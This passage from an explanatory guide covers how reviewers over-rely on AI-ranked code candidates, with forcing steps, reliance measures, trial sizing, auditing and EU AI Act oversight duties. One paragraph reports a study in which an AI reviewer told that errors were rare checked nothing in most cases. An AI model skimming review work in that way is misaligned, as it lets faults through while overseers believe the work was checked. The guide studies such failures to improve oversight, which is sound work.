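*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this step and two others with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had fewer carbohydrates and tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. In two ordinary designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the three forcing designs, people either answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, clicked a button to see it, or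 waited 30 seconds for it.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people working without AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72 to 67 per cent on the questions it got right, so the forcing steps may also have led people to reject some good advice. The three steps didn't differ significantly from one another, so these results give no reason to prefer judging first to a simple delay.

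Buçinca and colleagues also report that people liked the most effective designs least. When the AI was wrong, people who trusted and preferred their design more performed worse. On average, though, trust and preference did not differ significantly between the ordinary and the forcing designs, although people found the forcing designs more complex. The dislike was clearest among participants who said they enjoy demanding thinking. They rated their preference for the forcing designs at 3.44 out of 5 and for the ordinary ones at 3.75, but they followed the AI's wrong suggestions 57 per cent of the time with the forcing designs, compared with 77 per cent with the ordinary ones. A team that drops a forcing step because such reviewers complain might therefore be removing a step that helps them.

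Judging first can also make people cling to a bad first answer. Cohen and colleagues had 27 people solve visual puzzles alone, then again after seeing an AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Accuracy was 37.0 per cent alone, 49.8 per cent after the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after the explanation, although participants could see on screen that the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time. The more confident people were in their first answer, the less often they switched to the AI's. In a separate experiment, people saw the AI's answer at once and came much closer to its accuracy. They scored between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent with an AI that was right 60 per cent of the time. The puzzles and participants were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

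With code, the main drawback is having to read several diffs before getting any help. A quicker version asks the reviewer only for an expected result. Before the candidates appear, the reviewer of `split_cents` types what splitting 100 cents three ways should return, say 34, 33 and 33, and the tool runs all the candidates on that input. Candidate A fails this test, which the reviewer wrote without any influence from the ranker.

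### Showing the ranking only on request

Here the screen lists the candidates and offers a button that reveals the ranking. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to think harder about advice they had asked for, and they cite evidence that people sometimes resist unrequested advice when it contradicts their own idea. In their experiment, the button did no better or worse than the other two forcing steps.

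The button's usefulness depends on how often reviewers click it. If they click it on every change, they get the old screen with an extra click, and they get no benefit from the ranker if they never click it.

A tool can also give only part of an explanation and leave the reviewer to fill in the rest. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, de Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) gave people suggested answers with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. On these tasks, partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations, which gave people everything they needed to check the suggestion, reduced it more.

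### Random order with the scores hidden

The tool can shuffle the candidates, give them neutral names and hide the scores and comments until the reviewer has chosen. Shuffling spreads the advantage of coming first evenly over the candidates, though people still favour whichever one they see first. The experiments on forcing steps did not test shuffling, so the case for using it in code review is based on position effects seen with songs and other lists.

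Hiding a good ranking from a reviewer who doesn't read the code makes the result worse. A reviewer who always takes the first candidate in a random order gets the pool's average success rate. With PatchFusion's selection step, that would lower the share of correct picks from 84.2 to 77.6 per cent. Random order is therefore suitable for changes that someone will read and for close calls, where the ranker's order carries little information.

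### Requiring a reason to accept

A tool can keep the "accept" button inactive until the reviewer has answered a question or written a justification, but the evidence that this helps is weak.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested such questions on plans, the lists of steps that an AI proposes for a job. 214 people reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. One group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step. A second group had to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

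People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and people who answered the what-if question accepted the most. The difference between those two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. However, in a second analysis, which adjusted for the tasks and for differences between participants, the odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half as high with the assumptions question as with no question (odds ratio 0.45). Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions question, but their results don't show that it is better than asking nothing. Participants who had to answer both questions rated them the most helpful, but they didn't accept significantly fewer faulty plans than the control group either.

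A question about the code's assumptions would suit Candidate A, whose only line assumes that the total divides evenly. But participants in the experiment could pick from answers that a language model had written, and a model that had overlooked the remainder would probably not offer an answer that mentions it.

Writing something down did not clearly help in another setting. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer their choices, while a separate program watched the conversation. Without any warning, people followed the steering 71.7 per cent of the time. Warning them as it happened reduced this to 53.7 per cent. When they also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63.0 per cent, not significantly different from either of the other two. With only 30 people in each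 group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

The same paper cites a larger null result by Vejandla, Ray and colleagues, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026. By Poonsiriwong and colleagues' account, 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, and none of three forcing steps reduced the bias from the AI's recommendations. The failure was most marked among people who don't enjoy demanding thinking. So the benefit that Buçinca and colleagues found with meals may not carry over to other work, including code review.

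Requiring a written reason takes time on every change, and a reviewer in a hurry can write "looks good". If the tool requires anything, it should be an input and its result, because the tool can check those. A reviewer who enters "100 cents among 3" for Candidate A has to look at three shares of 33, which add up to only 99 cents.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

The steps so far try to make people work harder, but another approach is to make checking easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by being right. An explanation should then help only if it makes checking the answer clearly easier than working it out alone. Many earlier explanations did not meet this condition. For instance, reading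 an argument about a passage takes about as long as reading the passage.

They tested the idea in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI, normally right 80 per cent of the time, suggested one. The explanation showed the AI's path on the maze, and the path went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Result |
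|---|---|---|
| 1 (340 people) | maze size, and whether the path appeared | The path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, but not in small or medium ones. |
| 2 (170 more) | path drawn on the maze or written out as "left, up, right" | Over-reliance was higher with written directions, and no lower than with no explanation. |
| 3 (31 more) | how visible the AI's mistake was | When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion. |
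| 4 (114 people) | a bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each right answer | The larger bonus reduced over-reliance. |
| 5 (76 people) | how much an explanation was worth to people | People valued explanations more when they were easy to follow and when the maze was hard. |

In a small maze, people can trace the route themselves about as quickly as they can check the AI's, so the AI's coloured line saves them little time. In a maze of 50 by 50 squares, following the line until it hits a wall is much quicker than tracing the route. Written directions are slower to check than a line because the reader has to match each word to a square.

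The third study was exploratory, and its most striking result comes from very few people. The mazes also suited explanations, because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. A judge's comment that candidate A is "concise and readable" doesn't show the reviewer a mistake in that way. It is more like the written directions, because the reviewer has to match each claim to the code.

Cohen and colleagues' results fit this account. On logic questions, where readers can check a written argument against the written question, people who saw a language model's explanation corrected 47.5 per cent of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 27.5 per cent for people who saw the answer alone. On the visual puzzles, people who saw the same kind of explanation corrected 16.2 per cent, the lowest rate for any display, though the differences between displays fell just short of significance. Different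 models wrote the explanations for the two tasks, so the match between text and task may not fully explain the contrast.

### Inputs on which the candidates differ

For code, the closest thing to a line crossing a wall is an input on which two candidates return different results. To find the fault in A by reading, the reviewer has to know that `//` discards the remainder, think of a bill that doesn't divide evenly, and work out what A does with it. If the screen shows the shares A returns for such a bill, the reviewer only has to add up three numbers.

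| Input | A | B | C | Who or what can settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cents among 3 | total of 99 | total of 100 | total of 100 | The request, which says that the shares must add up to the bill |
| 100 cents among 0 | error | error | empty list | The person who made the request |

The second row states a previously unnoticed difference between B and C as a question that the requester can answer in a sentence. Someone else could not find that answer by reading carefully unless the calling code happened to reveal it.

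A program can often find such inputs easily. If the tool draws the number of people at random from 1 to 10 and the total from a wide range, A and B disagree on about 71 per cent of inputs, so a handful of tries will almost certainly reveal A's error. That range excludes zero people, so the tool also has to try boundary values such as zero, one, an empty list and a negative number. It should then group the disagreements by type and show the simplest of each, which a reviewer can take in faster than a table with hundreds of rows. For A and B, that could be 1 cent split between two people, where A returns 0 and 0 and B returns 1 and 0.

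A check this quick can be worthwhile even when the ranker is very good. For example, a one-minute check might find only 30 per cent of faults, and a bad merge might waste 300 minutes. By the earlier threshold for lighter checking, that check saves time on average unless the pick is more than 98.9 per cent likely to be right.

However, comparing A with its renamed copy can't reveal a bug, because they agree on every input. The tool should therefore also test each candidate against any requirement it can turn into a rule, such as "the shares add up to the bill". Many changes can't be tested as a function with inputs and outputs. For a change to a web page, the tool might have to run each version and show the pages side by side, and code that depends on the time or on chance will produce meaningless differences. A short list of differences may also narrow the reviewer's search, as ChatGPT's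 reviews did for the developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment. None of the experiments described here had programmers compare candidates, so the argument for using these displays in code review rests on the maze results and on reasoning.

### A "none of these" button

Reviewers who see a list tend to choose from it, even when every option is wrong. The tool should therefore offer a "none of these" option beside "accept" that is the same size and takes the same number of clicks. If accepting takes one click but rejecting all the candidates means closing the window, finding the original request and writing a new one, a tired reviewer has a reason to approve code they doubt.

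Clicking the button should immediately let the reviewer repair one of the candidates, write the change by hand, or send the request back with the failing input attached. Attaching the input matters because new runs from the same request may well repeat the fault. For A and its renamed copy, the tool could add "100 cents among 3 must return shares that total 100" to the request.

Reviewers will sometimes use the button to reject good code, so usable candidates will be discarded and new ones generated unnecessarily. The evidence for making it as easy to reject all the candidates as to accept one is indirect. It comes from the studies in which people picked from lists that contained no right answer, and none of those studies compared an easy way to reject the whole list with a difficult one.

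### When friction does harm

All of these steps take time on every change, including the many whose top pick is fine. If the ranker is better than the reviewer at judging the code, the extra thought may cause more mistakes than it prevents.

Suppose a reviewer catches half of the ranker's wrong picks but also rejects a tenth of the right ones. If the ranker is right on 95 of 100 changes, the reviewer rejects an average of 2.5 bad changes and 9.5 good ones. If the ranker is right on only 78, the reviewer rejects an average of 11 bad changes and about 8 good ones.

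Counting rejections treats both errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. A wrongly rejected change might waste 20 minutes on another run, while a bad merge wastes hours. The check is worth its cost if

(1 − p) × d × L > c + p × a × R

As before, p is the chance that the top pick is correct, c the time the check takes, d the chance that it finds a fault, and L the extra time that a bad merge wastes. The new terms are a, the chance that the reviewer rejects a correct pick, and R, the time lost when that happens. In the table, the full check takes 15 minutes, finds half the faults and rejects 10 per cent of correct picks. The quick check, a look at one differing input, takes a minute, finds 30 per cent of faults and rejects 1 per cent of correct picks. R is 20 minutes throughout, and all these figures are invented.

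| Top picks correct | Bad merge wastes | Check | Time saved per change | Time spent per change | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 300 minutes | full | 7.5 minutes | 16.9 minutes | no |
| 78% | 300 minutes | full | 33 minutes | 16.6 minutes | yes |
| 95% | 3,000 minutes | full | 75 minutes | 16.9 minutes | yes |
| 95% | 300 minutes | quick | 4.5 minutes | 1.2 minutes | yes |

This suggests giving every change the quick check, which takes little time, and adding the full check, with forcing steps, when a bad merge would do serious damage or the ranker's record on similar changes is poor or missing. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest saving the most effective forcing steps for the small share of cases in which they are likely to improve the decision.

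Under this rule, a weak reviewer can still overrule good picks on important changes. The tool can limit the damage by asking the reviewer for an input that makes the top pick fail. If the reviewer can't find one, a colleague should look at the objection, which may be a matter of taste or may concern a problem that tests rarely show, such as a security hole or a design that will be hard to maintain. The tool shouldn't block the rejection in the meantime, because that would again make accepting the easier choice.

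### A sequence for a low-risk and a high-risk change

The same function can be low-risk in one program and high-risk in another. Suppose first that `split_cents` belongs to a party-planning page that only suggests what each guest might pay, and that the ranker has a good record on changes like this.

1. The tool runs the existing tests, tries the candidates on random and boundary inputs, and removes any candidate that breaks a clear requirement.
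2. The screen shows the top pick with its record and the simplest input on which another candidate behaves differently.
3. The reviewer compares the results with the request. If the request doesn't cover the case, they decide what should happen.
4. The reviewer skims the diff for edits to anything they didn't ask to change.
5. The reviewer accepts the pick, takes another candidate or clicks "none of these".

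If the top pick turns out to be wrong in step 3, or the diff touches something sensitive in step 4, the reviewer switches to the longer sequence.

Now suppose that the function decides how much to charge each person's bank card.

1. Before seeing any candidate, the reviewer writes down a few inputs and the results they expect, including at least one awkward case. For 100 cents among three, they enter 34, 33 and 33. For zero people, they find out what the calling code needs or ask whoever made the request.
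2. The tool runs every candidate on those inputs and shows the results in random order, without scores, labels or comments.
3. The tool adds the inputs on which the candidates differ. The reviewer marks each one as settled by the request or as a decision for the requester.
4. The reviewer reads at least one of the remaining candidates in full, along with the code that calls it, and records a provisional choice, which may be "none of these".
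5. The tool reveals the ranking and the judge's comment. If the ranker prefers a different candidate, the reviewer looks for an input or a requirement that decides between the two before changing their choice.
6. A second person reviews the chosen code without seeing the first person's comments or the judge's, so that they don't just search the same lines again.
7. When the team merges the change, the inputs from steps 1 and 3 go into the project as permanent tests.

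## Testing the screen before release and monitoring it in use

Once a team has built its review screen, the easiest figure to collect is how often reviewers accept the top pick. A high acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether the ranker is good or the reviewers are inattentive. For example, reviewers on two hypothetical teams could each accept 95 of every 100 top picks, on one team because the ranker is good and on the other because the reviewers are inattentive.

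| | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right top picks | 95 | 78 |
| of which reviewers accept | 94 | 75 |
| Wrong top picks | 5 | 22 |
| of which reviewers accept | 1 | 20 |
| Wrong-pick acceptance rate | 20% | 91% |
| Right-pick rejection rate | 1% | 4% |

The wrong-pick acceptance rate is the share of wrong top picks that reviewers accept, and the right-pick rejection rate is the share of right top picks that they reject. A team needs both figures, because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a wrong-pick acceptance rate of zero. If a reviewer repairs a wrong pick before merging it, the team should count that as a rejection, because the reviewer caught the fault.

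### Comparing the pair with each member alone

Final correctness is the share of tasks that end with working code in the project. The team should compare it with the share the ranker would achieve if its top picks were all accepted without review, and with the share reviewers achieve when they see the candidates without a ranking. If the ranker alone does as well as the ranker and reviewer together, the review does not improve correctness. Since a reviewer can reject every candidate, the team should report separately how many tasks end in working code, faulty code or no code. It should also record the time spent, including repairs.

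Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, call reliance appropriate only if

accuracy with advice > the higher of (accuracy of the person alone, accuracy of the AI alone)

This is hard to achieve when people and the AI fail on the same tasks. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the questions that Xu and colleagues used for combining answers. Before building anything, a team can measure the same share by having reviewers choose among unranked candidates for past changes. If reviewers rarely succeed where the ranker fails, labels will not help much.

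### Measures based on the reviewer's first choice

Many experiments report how often people agreed with an AI or switched to its answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and point out that neither figure shows whether following the advice was right. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to answer, show them the advice, and let them answer again. They then calculate two ratios:

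relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Suppose reviewers first choose a faulty candidate on 30 tasks where the ranker's top pick works, and they switch to working code on 18 of them after seeing that pick. RAIR is then 18/30, or 0.60. On 10 other tasks, they first choose a working candidate, then see a faulty top pick, and they stay with working code on 7. RSR is then 7/10, or 0.70.

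Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures with 200 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was wrong on half of them. Some participants also saw which words had influenced the AI.

| | Advice alone | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

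The highlighting helped people accept correct advice (p = 0.05) without significantly changing how well they resisted wrong advice. But neither group was significantly more accurate with advice than without it, so neither met the standard for appropriate reliance.

A team should report RAIR and RSR separately, because one can improve while the other gets worse. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. An overall score can also improve even when people get no better at overriding wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but people overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7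 per cent with them.

RAIR and RSR exclude every case in which the person and the AI agree from the start because, according to Schemmer and colleagues, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. But if a reviewer first chooses Candidate A and the ranker also puts A first, the project still loses cents. The wrong-pick acceptance rate includes that case, so it better measures how much faulty code gets through. RSR is better for measuring how often the ranking leads people to abandon a good choice.

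Asking reviewers for a first choice before they see the ranking also changes the review, because it forces them to judge the candidates for themselves. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this kind of procedure. A team whose real screen shows the ranking immediately should test it that way, and use a separate group without a ranking to measure how well reviewers do alone.

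### Relying the right amount on the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to defining appropriate reliance as following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, because a person can't know in advance which advice is right. They also found that the definition led to contradictions. In some experiments, people with an AI's help did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they relied on it too little, yet most of their errors came from accepting its wrong advice.

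Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as the probability that someone follows the AI when its recommendation differs from their own choice. They compare it with the reliance of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. An invented example shows the difference. A reviewer and a ranker disagree 100 times, and exactly one of them is right each time.

| What settles the choice | Disagreements | Ranker right | Reviewer right |
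|---|---|---|---|
| the request | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| the calling code | 20 | 4 | 16 |

Always following the ranker gives 76 correct choices. An ideal reviewer would follow it only when the request determines the choice, which gives 88 correct choices (72 + 16). The possible gain is therefore 12, and the right level of reliance is 80 per cent.

Suppose a real reviewer also follows the ranker 80 per cent of the time but can't tell the two kinds of change apart. They make about 66 correct choices, fewer than the ranker alone, and accept about 19 of the 24 wrong picks, which looks like over-reliance. But if they followed the ranker 60 per cent of the time, still at random, they would make only about 55 correct choices.

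Guo and colleagues split the shortfall into two parts:

reliance loss = (best possible − best possible at the person's own level of reliance) / possible gain

discrimination loss = (best possible at that level − actual) / possible gain

Here the reliance loss is (88 − 88)/12, or 0, and the discrimination loss is (88 − 65.6)/12, or about 1.9. A warning to trust the ranker less would make this reviewer perform worse. Showing when the result depends on the calling code could help by giving the reviewer information they can't see.

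### A trial with four screens

A trial can measure the effect of each label by adding one at a time. Every screen should show the same code, test results and differing inputs, so that only the ranking and its labels change.

| Screen | What it adds | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking | candidates in random order | how reviewers do alone |
| Ranking only | the ranker's order and a marked top pick | the effect of a recommendation |
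| Ranking with flag | a confidence flag on picks above the threshold | the effect of the flag |
| Ranking with flag and close-call notice | a notice when the ranker can't separate two candidates | the effect of the notice |

The researchers should record how often reviewers using the screen without a ranking choose the candidate that the ranker would have put first. If reviewers choose a wrong top pick 20 per cent of the time unaided and 30 per cent of the time when it is marked, the recommendation accounts for only 10 of those 30 percentage points.

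The trial needs tasks with known answers. The team can take past changes, run new tests that the ranker never used, and have an experienced programmer read each candidate, since tests can also reject correct code. Some tasks should have a correct top pick, some a wrong one with a working alternative, and some no working candidate. A few should be close calls like B and C, where the request leaves the choice open. The researchers should analyse those separately because neither choice is simply wrong.

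The wrong picks used to test the screen should preferably be mistakes the ranker actually made. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in research papers, warns that planted errors may not resemble natural ones and that the most common natural errors may be those that reviewers miss. Similarly, a fault that a researcher invents for a code trial may be easier to spot than one the ranker missed.

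The participants should be programmers who know the kind of code they are reviewing but don't remember the particular changes. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used novices, so the published results provide little evidence about experts. The researchers should randomly assign each reviewer to one screen, because a reviewer who used several might carry expectations from the flagged screen to the unflagged one. Every group should get the same tasks, in an order shuffled for each person.

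### How many reviewers the trial needs

Suppose the team wants to know whether a flag raises the wrong-pick acceptance rate from 30 to 45 per cent. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power, meaning that the trial would detect such a rise four times out of five, each screen needs approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent decisions about wrong picks. With p₁ = 0.30 and p₂ = 0.45, this is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2475) / 0.0225, or about 160. Decisions about right picks don't count towards this number.

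Decisions by the same reviewer aren't independent, because some people check more carefully than others. If each reviewer makes m decisions about wrong picks and the correlation between them is ρ, the researchers have to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten such decisions per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. Each screen then needs about 304 decisions, or 31 reviewers, so the four screens need 124 reviewers in total.

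Giving each reviewer more tasks soon stops helping. The table assumes that a fifth of the top picks are wrong.

| Wrong picks per reviewer | Total tasks per reviewer | Reviewers per screen if ρ = 0.1 | Reviewers per screen if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 88 | 104 |
| 5 | 25 | 45 | 71 |
| 10 | 50 | 31 | 60 |
| 20 | 100 | 24 | 54 |

Fifty tasks at ten minutes each would take more than eight hours, so a practical trial needs short code changes or several sessions. The team can estimate ρ from a pilot.

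Detecting a smaller rise, from 30 to 40 per cent, would take about 68 reviewers per screen with ten wrong picks each and ρ at 0.1. Testing three pairs of screens at a total error rate of 5 per cent would raise the original 31 reviewers per screen to about 41. The close-call notice needs a separate calculation because it can affect only the tasks on which it appears.

Published experiments often include fewer decisions about wrong advice than one would expect from the number of participants. Cohen and colleagues, for example, collected only 80 such decisions per display, which may be why even large differences on their visual puzzles fell just short of statistical significance.

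Most teams can't recruit 124 reviewers, though a coding-tool company might. With six reviewers on each of two screens, a team could reliably detect a rise from 30 per cent only if it reached roughly 63 per cent. If the team finds no significant difference in such a trial, the flag may still be harmful.

### Too many wrong picks make reviewers alert

Making half the top picks wrong, as Schemmer and colleagues did with their advice, would save time in a trial, but it would probably make reviewers look more careful than they are at work. People search differently when faults are common. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled images missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms as targets became more common. In one of the studies, individual labellers missed more than half the targets when only 10 per cent of images contained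 one.

The same thing happened when one AI model checked another's work. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer looking for planted defects in company briefs checked more when told that errors were common. When told that the error rate was 2 per cent, it checked nothing in about three cases out of four. This is not direct evidence about people, but a team that lets a model do the first review should test it at a realistic error rate too.

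The confidence flag makes the problem worse. If a flag is right 95 per cent of the time, a reviewer has to see 200 flagged picks to encounter ten wrong ones. Putting ten wrong picks among only 20 flagged ones would make the flag right just half the time, and attentive reviewers would soon ignore it. One compromise is to include two wrong picks among 20 flagged ones, which makes the flag right 90 per cent of the time, and to recruit about 88 reviewers per screen.

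As a ranker improves, reviewers may catch a smaller share of its mistakes. If 22 of 100 picks are wrong and reviewers catch half, 11 faults get through. If 5 are wrong and reviewers catch one, 4 get through. The wrong-pick acceptance rate rises from 50 to 80 per cent, even though fewer faults reach the project.

### Logging and auditing accepted picks

After release, nobody knows which picks are wrong until something fails or someone checks. The tool should log enough to reconstruct what the reviewer saw:

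- the request and all the candidates, in the order shown
- the versions of the generator and the ranker, with the scores and the result of any repeated comparisons
- the exact wording of the flag, notice and comment
- the test results and differing inputs on the screen, and which of them the reviewer opened
- the decision, the time it took and any edits before merging

Without the wording, a team that later changes "likely correct" to "probably correct" won't be able to tell which phrase people were responding to.

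The team should then audit a random sample of the flagged picks that reviewers accepted. Someone who hasn't seen the flag or the first reviewer's comments gives each pick the full check. The sample has to be random because complaints and failed builds reveal only the faults that somebody has noticed.

The earlier minimum of 49 faultless picks to rule out a 6 per cent error rate holds only if the auditor finds every fault. An auditor who finds only 80 per cent of them would need 61 picks with no faults found to rule out the same rate.

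To estimate the wrong-pick acceptance rate, the team must audit some rejected picks as well as accepted ones. For example, if reviewers accepted 950 of 1,000 flagged picks last quarter and rejected 50, the team would audit a sample from each group.

| | Picks | Audited | Found faulty | Estimated faulty in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 950 | 100 | 4 | 38 |
| Rejected | 50 | 25 | 11 | 22 |

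About 60 flagged picks were wrong, so 94 per cent were right. Reviewers accepted 38 of the 60 wrong picks, a wrong-pick acceptance rate of 63 per cent, and rejected about 28 of the 940 right picks, or 3 per cent. These estimates are rough because there were only 4 faults in 100 audits. The true share of faulty picks among those accepted could be between about 1 and 10 per cent, which would put the wrong-pick acceptance rate between roughly a third and four-fifths.

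### Telling reviewers and recalibrating

When an accepted pick later fails, the team should tell the reviewer who accepted it. Reviewers need to see outcomes to learn to discount a misleading score, as Li and Steyvers' participants did. The message should link the failure to what the reviewer saw on the original screen: "You accepted A on 3 March. It was labelled likely to work. It loses a cent when splitting 100 cents three ways." The team should also tell reviewers when an audit finds no problems and when they rejected a pick that worked, because hearing only about failures could teach them to distrust a good ranker.

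The team has to measure the flag's success rate again whenever it changes the generator or ranker. It can run a new ranker on stored candidates before release, which takes no reviewer time. A new generator requires new candidates because it may make different mistakes. The tool should withhold the confidence flag until there are enough audited outcomes.

Between audits, some patterns in the log should prompt a closer look.

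| Sign | Possible explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval times fall, but audits find as many faults as before | reviewers are skimming | compare changes of similar size, and audit more of the fastest approvals |
| More picks carry the flag, but fewer of them prove correct | the scores have drifted | withdraw the flag and recalibrate |
| Reviewers rarely click "none of these", though audits find tasks with no working candidate | rejecting is too much trouble, or reviewers only compare candidates | simplify the button and show a failing input |
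| Reviewers spend as long on flagged picks as on unflagged ones | they ignore the flag or don't understand it | interview a few reviewers, then remove or reword it |

Falling approval times are good news if audits also find fewer faults, because the ranker may have improved enough to justify lighter checks. The team shouldn't punish slow reviewers or reward fast ones, since either would encourage the skimming it is trying to detect.

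### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law mentions automation bias by name. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to stay aware that they may trust the output too readily, and to disregard or override it.

The duty covers only high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, these include certain AI systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI in some regulated products. A tool that ranks code candidates for a programmer will usually fall outside these categories.

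Reviewers' awareness of automation bias is also hard to verify. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it remains difficult to define when overseers recognise the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes. A warning on the screen might make reviewers aware of the bias without changing what they accept, so a measurement such as the wrong-pick acceptance rate is needed to detect this.

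The duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market by those dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.
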